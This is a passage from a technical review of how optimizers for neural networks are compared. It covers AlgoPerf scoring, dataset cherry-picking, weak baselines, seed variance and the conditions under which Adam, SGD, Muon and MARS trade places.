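The winner reached only six of the nine targets, missing language modeling and both ImageNet tasks. No submission reached the ResNet-50 target. On five of its six, the winner was the fastest or took at most 13% longer than the fastest, earning nearly a full point on each. On the molecule task, it took 3.4 times as long as Muon and earned only 0.2. These points add up to about 5.1, and dividing by nine gives its score of 0.57.

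Language modeling alone would have produced a very different ranking. The two fastest submissions on that task came seventh and twelfth overall, and the overall winner was one of only two submissions that missed the task's target.

Submissions using the same optimizer also ranked very differently. The two Muon submissions came sixth and tenth, and the four versions of Schedule-Free AdamW came first, third, fifth and seventh. To explain the gap between Muon's two scores, Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Moving the JAX version to PyTorch added 0.012 to its score, and dividing the matrix calculations among the GPUs added 0.017. Switching to the other submission's hyperparameters added 0.109, so most of the gap came from tuning.

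Some apparent interactions between optimizer and workload came from differences in software. The revised Schedule-Free AdamW used the same core hyperparameters in JAX and PyTorch, but the two versions reached different sets of targets. Each ResNet-50 step took 2.4 times as long in PyTorch as in JAX, while each DeepSpeech step took more than five times as long in JAX.

### An AdEMAMix submission that was really AdamW

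AdEMAMix extends AdamW with a second, much slower moving average of the gradient, so that old gradients influence the weights for longer. A warmup gradually lengthens this average and increases its contribution to the update. The second-placed submission used a 500,000-step warmup, but the planned training lengths of the nine workloads were about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so even the longest run would have ended less than a quarter of the way through the warmup. The second average remained almost the same as the first and had little influence, so the submission behaved like well-tuned AdamW with slightly rescaled steps.

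Anyone who read only the leaderboard would have taken second place as strong evidence for AdEMAMix. Testing on nine workloads could not expose the mistake, because the times were accurate for the code that ran. The organizers found the mistake by comparing the warmup setting with the lengths of the runs.

A second AdEMAMix submission set the warmup to 60% of each workload's planned length, so the slow average came into use. It reached the language-modeling target in 27% of the time budget, compared with 38% for the submission that was effectively AdamW. A paper about language modeling could have truthfully reported this as a 1.4× speedup. But with the same configuration, the second submission missed six of the nine targets and finished twelfth.

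### A fault that showed only on some networks

Schedule-Free AdamW keeps a base set of weights z, a running average x of those weights, and a mixture y of the two. It computes gradients at y, but the finished model uses x. This caused a problem in networks with batch normalization, whose layers rescale the signals inside the network using their mean and variance. During training, these layers compute the mean and variance from the current batch and also store running estimates for use on new data. The original submission collected these estimates at y but applied them at x, where the signals had a different mean and variance.

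On ResNet-50, validation accuracy stopped improving because of this mismatch. Transformer language models usually normalize each token separately and store no running estimates, so a developer who tested only on language models would never have seen the fault. A developer who tested only on ResNet-50 might have rejected the method because of an implementation error. The failure did not stand out in the first competition, where only one submission reliably reached the ResNet-50 target.

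The revised version stops collecting estimates at y and makes an extra pass through the network at x on every third step. ResNet-50 training became stable but still fell short of the target. The developers also changed the weight decay and the weight averaging, so the fix alone may not explain why the PyTorch version's score rose from 0.467 to 0.568.

### Whether the other tasks still matter

Many people who buy large amounts of computing time train only language models, and could object that eight of AlgoPerf's nine workloads are irrelevant to them. Muon, which AlgoPerf ranked sixth, supports their case. It came out of a speed contest on a single language-modeling task, and the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) notes that developers have since used it to train frontier-scale models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

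The objection is right that these developers need to know the gain on their own kind of workload, and that an average over MRI scans and click prediction is a poor estimate of it. But language-modeling tasks also differ from one another, and Wen and colleagues found smaller gains on larger models. The best settings also depend on the length of training. Semenov and colleagues report in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* that SOAP overtakes AdEMAMix in long runs unless AdEMAMix's second average is made even slower. Ignoring AlgoPerf's other eight workloads would leave a single benchmark again, on one small language model. A test with many language-modeling workloads would serve these developers better.

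AlgoPerf's strict targets can also be criticized, because a submission that just misses one gets the same zero as one that fails completely. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore rescored the submissions with easier targets. When they relaxed every target by 10%, the working version of AdEMAMix rose from twelfth to second, and the version that was effectively AdamW fell from second to seventh. With targets relaxed by 12%, the PyTorch version of Muon rose from sixth to first. Evidently, many of the failures that lowered Muon's and AdEMAMix's ranks were near misses.

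Relaxing every target by the same percentage shortens some tasks far more than others. With targets 10% easier, the NAdamW baseline needed only about 5% of its original time on click prediction, but 75% on language modeling. For the language model, a 12% higher perplexity means a loss higher by 0.11, which exceeds the largest gap between Muon and AdamW in the tests by Wen and colleagues (0.065). The relaxed target therefore compares optimizers while their ranking can still change, and before most submissions have finished lowering their learning rates. Muon's rise to first place shows that it makes fast early progress on many tasks, but doesn't show that it would still lead at the end of training.

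Having to use one configuration for every workload handicaps some methods. Even for NAdamW, the best learning rates for the two speech networks barely overlapped, even though both train on the same recordings. Kasimbeg and colleagues measured the handicap by running four optimizers with 100 settings each on all nine workloads. They scored each run by dividing the time budget by the time needed to reach the target, which they estimated for runs that came close, and averaged the scores over the workloads. They then compared the average for the best single setting with the average when each workload had its own best setting. DiLoCo, in the table below, alternates blocks of AdamW steps with a larger momentum step.

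| Optimizer | Best shared setting | Best setting for each workload | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 66% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 42% |

With a separate setting for each workload, Muon was well ahead of NAdamW, but with one shared setting it was slightly behind. Muon's lead may come largely from one task, because workloads that finish very early dominate this kind of average. Its time on the molecule task in the main ranking would alone contribute about 0.67 of the 1.97 average. The percentages also depend on the range of settings searched. The researchers varied DiLoCo's main learning rate only about threefold, compared with 500-fold for NAdamW, and a narrower range leaves less to gain from tuning each workload separately.

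Distributed Shampoo won the first competition under rules that allowed five tries per workload, which supports the view that matrix-based optimizers benefit from some tuning. A developer who can do a few tuning runs on each task therefore has more reason to try Muon or Shampoo than the 2026 ranking suggests. The ranking was measured under conditions close to those of a developer who has to use one untested configuration on a new task.

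## Which datasets and runs papers report

In an ordinary paper, the developers of a method choose the datasets, run the experiments and decide which results to include, whereas AlgoPerf's organizers choose the workloads and publish every score. Other researchers have studied developers' choices by re-ranking existing results on different sets of datasets, and by surveying published papers and the people who write them.

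### Re-ranking models on subsets of a benchmark

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 language models by their average scores on different subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

Six of the 55 models came first on at least one set of four tasks, and the other 49 or so would not have come first whichever four were chosen. The choice of tasks decided which of the leading models won, but it could not put a poor model first. Many of the models were variants of one basic design, so the differences between the leaders may have been small enough for seed noise to explain some of the changes in winner.

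On other benchmarks, Dehghani and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely the ranking from a single task matched the overall ranking. The correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. For 32 models on 19 image tasks, the average was about 0.60, which means that a single task put about 80% of pairs in the overall order, on average, if there were no ties. For seven game-playing methods on 46 Atari games, the average was 0.49, or about 75% of pairs. In a comparison of eleven Transformers designed for long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks ranked separately.

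*SELECTOR* (2022) reports that two standard suites of test problems led to different conclusions about black-box optimization algorithms. These algorithms search for the best input to a function without using gradients.

### Choosing datasets to make a method win

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, asked how many methods a researcher could present as the best by choosing the right datasets. They compared thirteen forecasting methods, seven classical and six based on neural networks. They say they used thirteen datasets, although their table lists fourteen. For each method, they looked for a given number of datasets on which it ranked first, second or third.

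| Datasets in the comparison | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
| 4 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
| 6 | – | 77% (10 of 13) |

Forecasting papers typically use three to six datasets. Roque and colleagues report that using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, which would fit a drop from seven methods that could be presented as best to four. The neural network Informer ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet a researcher could have presented it as the best method by reporting only five of them.

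These percentages show the most that selecting datasets could achieve. A method counts as a possible winner if it comes first on just one of the more than 700 possible sets of four datasets. A researcher who chose four datasets at random would be much less likely to get a set that favored a particular weak method. The percentages also don't measure how many researchers actually selected datasets to favor a method.

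This evidence comes from forecasting, so the percentages should not be applied to optimizers. The thirteen methods range from repeating last season's value to large neural networks, and the data range from yearly to hourly series. Methods this different are likely to suit different datasets. Two optimizers that train the same network have more in common, so their ranking may change less from one dataset to another.

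In AlgoPerf's first competition, Distributed Shampoo was faster than the baseline on all seven workloads that both completed, so reporting only some of those seven could have changed the size of the gain but not its direction. The comparison between Shampoo and Schedule-Free AdamW was closer, and leaving out one workload was enough to change the winner.

### How many researchers repeat their runs

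Papers can also be selective about runs, and many report only one per method. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) examined a random sample of 454 papers selected for talks at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Of these, 225 trained and tested deep-learning systems, and only 19.5% of those (about 44) repeated identical training runs to measure how much the results varied. The share was 18.7% at conferences on machine learning and computer vision, and 25% at those on software engineering and computer systems.

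Pham and colleagues also surveyed people who had contributed code to public deep-learning projects. Of 901 respondents, 31.9% did not know that identical training runs can give different results, and another 21.8% were unsure. When the question specified fixed seeds, 83.8% did not know or were unsure whether results could still vary. Awareness had almost no correlation with experience in deep learning (r = 0.03).

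Only 5.4% of the people invited to take the survey replied, and they may not be typical. More than half of them worked in industry, and many may never have written a research paper. The survey therefore gives a rough idea of awareness among programmers in 2020, while the count of papers is more direct evidence about published research.

Pham and colleagues had found differences of up to 2.9 percentage points between runs with fixed seeds. To find out whether the missing repetitions mattered, they looked for papers that used the same networks as their experiments and reported a smaller gain than this. They found 33, of which 23 did not mention repeated runs, and concluded that noise had probably affected the results of these 23.

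The threshold is too strict for some of them. The 2.9 points are the gap between the best and worst of 16 runs of one image network. With normally distributed noise, the expected range of 16 runs is about 3.5 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was roughly 0.8 points. Two standard errors of the difference between two single runs would be 2.3 points. By this estimate, a gain of 2.5 points would probably be real even from single runs, but a gain of 0.8 points, which one paper reported over the same network, could easily be luck.

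Practice may have improved since 2020. Several of the 2026 optimizer papers described earlier used three to five seeds, but these examples don't establish how common that is.

### The setups behind ten speedup claims

Repeated runs would not have fixed a weak baseline. Ranganath notes that papers on optimizers for language models differ in model size, data, batch size, schedule and tuning effort, which makes it hard to tell where a reported gain came from. Wen and colleagues looked into this for the claims they retested and several others. The table combines their findings with details from the original papers.

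| Method | Claimed speedup | Conditions of the original comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | AdamW's peak learning rate was below 0.0006 |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW, FOCUS, Adam with blockwise learning rates | 2× each | AdamW baseline similar to Sophia's |
| Muon (Moonshot's experiments) | 2× | AdamW's learning rate was 0.0008–0.0009 on models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at 1× Chinchilla |
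| SWAN and DION | 2× and 3× | Training lasted for less than 1× Chinchilla |
| SPlus | 2× | Constant learning rate |
| SOAP | 1.4× | Models of 360 and 660 million parameters |

Five of the ten claims rest on similar AdamW baselines with low learning rates, so one shared weakness could have inflated all five findings of a 2× speedup over AdamW. Moonshot's learning rate was also less than half the 0.002 that Wen and colleagues found best for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. SOAP had the smallest claimed speedup, and its speedup when retested on two mid-sized models was only slightly lower, at 1.2–1.3×.

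A paper can have an honest reason for using a low learning rate for AdamW. Moonshot matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's so that both could use the same settings, and Wen and colleagues explain that this works better at a low rate. The first version of the MARS paper included a test in which raising AdamW's rate to 0.003 improved its results significantly, but someone who saw only the 2× figure would not have known about it.

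Wen and colleagues conclude that rigorous, fair tuning is still the exception in optimizer research. Their appendix supports this for ten prominent claims, but they did not sample the literature at random, so the appendix can't be used to estimate how many optimizer papers have weak baselines.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Such an estimate exists for a neighboring field. Engineers model fluids with partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which quantities such as velocity and pressure change in space and time. Standard programs solve these equations numerically, and many researchers have tried to solve them faster with neural networks. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard method. Of the 82 they found,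 76 claimed that the network beat the standard method and four reported that it did worse.

McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each of the 76 papers followed two rules. The first was to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run much faster on a coarser grid but loses some accuracy, so comparing an accurate solver with a less accurate network exaggerates the network's speed. The second rule was to compare the network with an efficient standard method for the equation. Sixty papers (79%) broke at least one rule, even though McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

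They then used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten papers. In seven, the standard method now beat the neural network. One reported speedup of 1,000× shrank to 7×, and another of 12× became a slowdown of at least 35×. Most of the ten were highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

McGreivy and Hakim also checked whether negative results were going unreported. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only positive ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. They then compared the 76 papers with 60 others on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation directly and are known to be slower than standard solvers. Relative speed appeared in the abstracts of 80% of the 76 papers with a favorable result, but only 8% of the 60 with an unfavorable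 one. Only 12% of those 60 mentioned it anywhere in the paper.

This is strong evidence that the result influences what researchers report, but some of the difference may have another cause. Physics-informed networks are useful for more than speed, such as for estimating unknown quantities from measurements, so their developers may have considered a speed comparison irrelevant. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that their evidence does not prove biased reporting.

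Optimizer research has a similar but less severe problem. Both fields reward developers for beating an established method, and the strength of that method depends on how well the developers set it up. Better baselines reversed most of the ten fluid results, whereas careful tuning of AdamW reduced the claimed speedups but left several matrix-based optimizers with a real advantage.

### Four ways a paper becomes selective

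A researcher who cherry-picks deliberately leaves out datasets because the method does badly on them. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how well this can work by testing an intentionally foolish method, which deletes the first quarter of every time series before comparing it with others. The method clearly beat the baseline on twenty chosen datasets but was not an improvement on the whole archive. Direct evidence of intent is rare, but Dehghani and colleagues cite a 2015 announcement from the ImageNet contest as evidence that competitors gained an edge by using the test set more than others did.

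Researchers can also leave failures unreported without meaning to mislead. They may abandon a dataset because training was unstable, or assume that an early failure came from a bug. Dehghani and colleagues add that researchers often leave out unsuccessful experiments to avoid negative reviews. McGreivy and Hakim emphasize good intentions as well as bad incentives, since people looking for ways to make a technique useful are less interested in reporting where it isn't. Whatever the motive, omitting a dataset inflates the published average gain if the researcher would have kept it had the method done well on it.

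Many teams copy their tests from earlier papers. Dehghani and colleagues checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and found that all of them used GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Reviewers often ask for results on a familiar benchmark, so using another one is risky. Copying helps prevent a team from cherry-picking tasks after seeing its own results. But seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve the relationship between two or more pieces of text, which favors networks that process these together. When a whole field uses the same tests, methods that suit them are more likely to be published and developed further, so selection still takes place across papers.

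The remaining cause is a lack of computing power. A team with enough for only two language-model runs will report one run per method on one dataset, without omitting any results. Its estimate is imprecise but does not systematically favor the new method if both methods are equally well tuned. They often aren't, because the team has usually spent months adjusting its own method and has little computing time left for the baseline. Even with equal tuning, readers who notice only the largest gains from many such teams will tend to overestimate the improvement, an effect known as the winner's curse.

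Some questionable practices have small effects when every method benefits equally. Textbooks advise against tuning hyperparameters on the test set used for the final score, but the public code for several well-known models does this. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* by training 36,000 models on two image-style tasks and three language tasks. They tried 30 random settings at a time, including different seeds, and picked the best using either the test data or separate validation data. Using the test data raised scores, but often by less than other sources of noise, and the ranking of models hardly changed when all of them were tuned this way.

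Fregonara and colleagues still consider it unfair to compare a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data, and they ask researchers to disclose any tuning on test data. Their result applies only to choices made within a dataset. Dropping the datasets on which a new method loses would favor that method even if every model were tuned the same way.

### Why a finished paper rarely shows what happened

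Suppose a paper reports that a new optimizer beats AdamW on three datasets. Its developers may have tested only those three, because their budget allowed no more or because an earlier paper used them, or they may have tested ten and left out seven. The published table would be the same either way, but the evidence would be much weaker if they had left out seven. If the optimizer is no better than AdamW and wins on each dataset with probability one half, it will win on three out of three datasets one time in eight, but on at least three out of ten about 95% of the time.

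*The UCR Time Series Archive* discusses a paper that tested a method on 48 of the archive's 85 datasets and described them as "small-scale". The choice could have been innocent, but an outsider can't tell whether the researchers chose these 48 before or after seeing the results.

Error bars describe only the results a paper reports, so they don't show whether its authors dropped a dataset. *Greedy Alignment Principle for Optimizer Hyperparameter Selection* (2025) includes a checklist with questions about whether authors report error bars, how they calculated them and which sources of variation they cover. Authors can answer all of these questions honestly after dropping a dataset.

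Some recent papers disclose how the researchers chose their seeds and settings. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a study of optimizers for Transformers, states that the researchers fixed each pool of seeds before the experiments and did not pick any seed afterwards. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) reports more precautions. The researchers tuned every method on five seeds and froze the chosen settings before testing them on new seeds. They also wrote down the main measures and success thresholds in advance, and marked any unplanned interpretations.

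These statements, if true, rule out specific kinds of selection, but readers usually have to trust them, whereas a dated public plan would let readers check. Without one, evidence of selection tends to come from sources outside the finished paper, such as an earlier draft, public training logs or another team's tests. McGreivy and Hakim, for example, found signs of unpublished failures by comparing papers. Some methods that had succeeded on one equation did worse when later researchers tried them on other equations, and some results failed to reproduce under nearly identical conditions.

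## Changing one condition at a time: data, architecture, batch size and scale

To learn why an optimizer wins on one workload and loses on another, researchers change one condition at a time, such as the data or the batch size, retune both optimizers and measure how the gap in performance changes. They have studied the gap between Adam and SGD most closely. Adam does much better than SGD on most language models, but on image classifiers it often does only slightly better, or worse.

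### Rare words and Adam's advantage

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) traced part of this gap to word frequencies. A language model predicts the next token, so each token in its vocabulary is a class. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. If GPT-2's 50,257 tokens followed this law exactly, about a third of text would be tokens at least a thousand times rarer than the most common one. Image datasets such as CIFAR-10 usually have about the same number of images in each class.

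A simplified model shows why rare classes slow down SGD. Suppose each class k has one weight wₖ, whose best value is zero, and the total loss is

f(w) = Σ πₖ · ½wₖ²

where πₖ is the frequency of the class. The gradient for wₖ is πₖwₖ, so after t steps of gradient descent with learning rate α, the weight has shrunk to

wₖ(t) = (1 − απₖ)ᵗ wₖ(0)

The learning rate can't go much above 1/π₁ without making learning unstable for the most common class. At α = 1/π₁, the model learns that class in a single step. For a class a thousand times rarer, 90% of the original error in the weight remains after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so πₖ cancels out and the model learns all classes at about the same speed.

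In a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia articles, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on all of them. To test whether rarity was the cause, Kunstner and colleagues changed the class frequencies in image data. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes. They added about 10,000 classes of five images each by copying digits and putting a barcode in one corner. On the original digits, both optimizers brought the training loss to zero. On the altered set, gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which made up half the data. The same happened on ImageNet, where SGD and Adam did about equally well on evenly sized classes but SGD fell behind when class sizes followed Zipf's law.

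Kunstner and colleagues also found the gap when each step used the whole dataset, so the noise of small batches could not be the cause. They found it in a linear model trained on random inputs, so it did not require a deep network. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD. But they don't consider rare classes the only cause, and they could construct datasets with very uneven classes on which gradient descent learned everything quickly.

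### Gaps that rare words don't explain

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested this and other explanations on a wider range of workloads. They trained Transformers and other networks on each of four kinds of data: web text, ImageNet-21K photographs, the human genome and drug-like molecules. For every combination, they tuned the learning rate and momentum of Adam and SGD and compared the final training losses.

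The genome has almost no rare tokens, because it is read one letter at a time with a vocabulary of five, and the four common letters appear about equally often. SGD's loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. On the molecules, the network predicts a number, so there are no classes, and SGD's error was about 20% higher. ImageNet-21K has many rare classes, since the sizes of its 19,167 classes roughly follow Zipf's law. Yet a vision transformer trained on it at a batch size of 256 reached a loss about 12% lower with SGD than with Adam. Rare classes are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for Adam to outperform SGD.

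Zhang and colleagues also repeated one of Kunstner and colleagues' experiments, on an ImageNet subset with Zipf-like class frequencies. With the original vision transformer, Adam's final loss was 0.183 lower than SGD's. With a more modern version and a limit on gradient size, the gap was 0.012, about 93% smaller. The activation function, input layer and gradient limit all changed together, so the test can't show which of them mattered. The older network still had a large gap, so the test doesn't refute the original finding, but it does show that the effect of rare classes depends on the network and the training recipe.

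Another experiment gives the rare-word explanation some support for language models. Zhang and colleagues trained most of a 50-million-parameter model with SGD and only selected layers with Adam. Using Adam for the output layer alone removed 69% of the gap. This layer has a separate set of weights for each token, so rare tokens should cause the most trouble there. Using Adam for the normalization layers alone removed only about a tenth of the gap. The gap remained when the model's attention layers were replaced with convolutions, so attention is not necessary to produce it.

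### Turning one network into another

To isolate architecture, Zhang and colleagues kept the dataset fixed at ImageNet-21K and changed a ResNet-50 step by step until it resembled ConvNeXt, a newer image network that borrows from Transformers. They first replaced batch normalization with layer normalization, which rescales each example separately, then replaced the ReLU activation with the smoother GeLU, and finally used convolutions that process each channel separately. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

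| Network | Loss with Adam | Loss with SGD | Better optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | SGD by 0.80 |
| With layer normalization | 7.725 | 7.162 | SGD by 0.56 |
| With GeLU | 6.275 | 6.306 | Adam by 0.03 |
| With channel-by-channel convolutions | 6.071 | 6.791 | Adam by 0.72 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | Adam by 0.93 |

A developer testing Adam against SGD on ImageNet-21K could therefore correctly report a large, repeatable win for either optimizer, depending on the network.

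The changes also interact. When Zhang and colleagues made each change alone, SGD's lead of 0.80 fell to 0.56 with layer normalization, 0.58 with GeLU and 0.65 with the new convolutions. If these effects simply added up, SGD would still have led by about 0.21 after all three changes. Instead, Adam led by 0.72. Experiments that change only one factor at a time can therefore badly underestimate how much the ranking will change on a network that differs in several ways.

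According to the inclusion argument of Choi and colleagues, a fully tuned Adam should not lose to momentum SGD, because Adam can imitate it when ε is large enough. Zhang and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate and momentum but not ε, so SGD's wins in their results are over Adam as people normally use it, not over the best that Adam can do.

### The batch size at which the ranking changes

Zhang and colleagues found that, across their workloads, larger batches moved the advantage from SGD towards Adam when the amount of training data was held fixed. They call the batch size at which the two perform equally well the crossover batch size. It was largest for the networks trained on ImageNet-21K, which fits SGD's long success with images. Two workloads had no crossover in the range tested. Adam did better on the genome data even with one sequence per batch, while SGD did better with ResNet-50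 even at 65,536 images per batch.

Gradient noise could explain the pattern. Adam moves every weight by a similar amount, so its step resembles one that uses only the sign of each gradient. In a small batch, noise can make many of these signs wrong, and Adam still moves those weights nearly a full step in the wrong direction. Larger batches make the signs more reliable. With a fixed amount of data, they also allow fewer steps, which favors an optimizer that makes more progress per step.

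Zhang and colleagues express this idea with known upper bounds on how slowly two simplified methods converge. One method stands in for Adam and uses only signs, and the other stands in for SGD with a limit on gradient size. The difference between the bounds has three terms. Two of them always favor SGD. The third grows with the batch size B and is proportional to

B · (L∞^(3/4) / d^(1/4) − L₂^(3/4))

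where d is the number of weights and L₂ and L∞ measure how sharply the loss curves. In a simple bowl-shaped loss, L₂ is the curvature in the steepest direction and L∞ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The term is negative, and so favors Adam, when L∞/L₂ is less than d^(1/3). With a million weights, the total curvature must be less than 100 times the largest one. Adam can then overtake SGD at large batch sizes if a few steep directions account for much of the curvature. If the curvature is spread more evenly, SGD stays ahead at every batch size.

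The model allows a crossover, an Adam lead throughout, or an SGD lead throughout, so finding all three in experiments only weakly supports it. Measuring L∞/L₂ in the actual networks would be a stronger test.

Some of SGD's lead at small batch sizes also came from how Adam was tuned. To keep the tuning budgets similar, Zhang and colleagues set Adam's β₁ and β₂ to the same value. When they tuned the two separately for a language model with 16 sequences per batch, Adam with a β₂ of 0.999 did about as well as SGD. Most of their searches also used learning rates ten times apart, which is too coarse to show exactly where Adam overtakes SGD. The shift towards Adam at larger batch sizes is better established, and it also appeared with larger models and on data held out from training.

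Training length also matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained a vision transformer for more passes through ImageNet-21K at a fixed batch size, the gap between the optimizers shrank towards zero, whichever had been ahead. A language model trained for 80 passes through a small set of stories reached a very low training loss with either optimizer. But SGD stayed behind in a single pass through a billion tokens of web text, which is closer to how developers train large models.

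### Muon on matrix factorization

Muon's advantage also depends on the problem. Muon transforms whole matrices, so it might be expected to do well on matrix factorization, which means writing a given matrix as the product of two smaller ones. *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW, plain gradient descent and a method that uses only the signs of the gradient. On most problems, it tested 20 or 25 learning rates per method, with three seeds each.

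The problems came in three main kinds. In plain factorization, the program sees the whole matrix. In completion, it sees only a fifth of the entries. In nonnegative factorization, no entry of the two factors may be negative. The condition number κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the target matrix, and a large κ makes the problem harder. These are some of the final losses after tuning:

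| Problem | Muon | AdamW | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factorization, κ = 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Plain factorization, κ = 625 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13 |
| Completion, κ = 1 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Completion, κ = 625 | 0.0098 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Nonnegative, rank 10, uniform spectrum | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0061 | 0.48 |
| Nonnegative, rank 50, uniform spectrum | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 |

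AdamW beat Muon on plain factorization, the two performed about equally on completion, and Muon usually won by a wide margin on nonnegative factorization. Parviz and colleagues suggest that Muon's updates keep the nonnegative factors from duplicating one another. However, AdamW matched Muon on nonnegative factorization at rank 50 in the table, and on a smoother nonnegative problem built from distances between random points.

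The choice of learning rate could reverse these results. The best learning rates for different methods typically differed by a factor of 30 to 1,300, depending on the type of problem. In nearly all of 19 settings, the ranking at a common default of about 0.001 differed from the ranking after tuning. The tuning covered only the learning rate, so a different momentum value might have helped Muon.

These experiments are weak evidence about language models. In many of them, the leading methods recovered the matrix almost exactly and differed only in how close to zero they brought the loss, whereas a language model's loss stays far above zero. The experiments are better evidence against the claim that Muon's update is superior wherever the weights form a matrix.

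Experiments that test parts of the update rules separately also give mixed results. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) reports that flattening the singular values, as Muon does, improved plain momentum, but that flattening updates already rescaled by Adam's running average of squared gradients did not beat Adam. *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers* (2025) reports that all the matrix-based methods tested beat Adam after tuning. SOAP made the most progress per step, although Muon flattened the singular values more accurately. Both papers find that adapting to the size or variance of gradients helps, but their results differ on how much the matrix step adds. One possible reason is that *Delving into Muon and Beyond* used no weight decay, which other researchers have found important for Muon.

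### Two language-model benchmarks with opposite rankings

Optimizer rankings can disagree even when two groups study the same kind of model. Semenov and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ranked AdEMAMix and MARS above Muon. Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above MARS. Both groups tuned carefully, and Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so the two rankings directly conflict only over MARS and Muon. The setups differed in several ways:

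| | Benchmark with MARS ahead | Benchmark with Muon ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 124–720 million parameters | 130 million to 1.2 billion |
| Text | Web text | Web text, code and mathematics |
| Length of each training text | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Batch size, smallest model | 16,000–262,000 tokens | At least 400,000 tokens |
| Batch size, 720 million parameters | 1 million tokens | – |
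| Typical learning rates, larger models | 0.001–0.002 | 0.004–0.008 |

Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the disagreement. MARS and AdEMAMix both reduce the noise in gradients, which should help most when batches are small. The batch sizes reflected the hardware. Wen and colleagues had 128 chips, together equivalent to about 12 Nvidia H100s, and needed large batches to keep them all in use. The other group appears to have used one to eight H100s, for which smaller batches were practical.

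The results from Semenov and colleagues, who varied the batch size, do not fit this explanation well. If small batches had caused MARS's lead, the lead should have shrunk as the batches grew. Instead, MARS did poorly at 16,000 tokens and better with larger batches. It was second only to AdEMAMix at 262,000 tokens, and still second at a million tokens with the 720-million-parameter model. In the shortest runs with the smallest batches, a version of Muon with weight decay on all its weights came first.

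Differences in tuning are a more likely cause, at least for the larger models. Wen and colleagues point out that Semenov and colleagues carried over learning rates from smaller models and did not retune all of them. Wen and colleagues also improved Muon's results by tuning separate learning rates for its matrices and for the embedding layers. Semenov and colleagues list a separate matrix learning rate among the settings they tuned for plain Muon, but not for the version with full weight decay, which performed much better.

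The learning-rate schedule may also have contributed. Semenov and colleagues used a cosine schedule for their main ranking. In a separate test, most optimizers did best with it, but Muon did better with warmup-stable-decay. They estimate that the difference between the schedules generally amounts to less than 5% of the compute, so the schedule alone is unlikely to explain the ranking. A direct test would run MARS and Muon on the same text at both ends of the batch-size range, retuning every setting each time.

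Retuning is necessary because the best settings change with batch size, and not always in the same way. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares hundreds of rules for adjusting the settings as batches grow. On a language model, the best shared rule kept the learning rates fixed and raised the weight decay on matrices in proportion to the batch size. On small images, the best rule kept weight decay fixed and raised the learning rates with the square root of the batch size. An experimenter who applied the language-model rule to both tasks would change the quality of the tuning along with the batch size.

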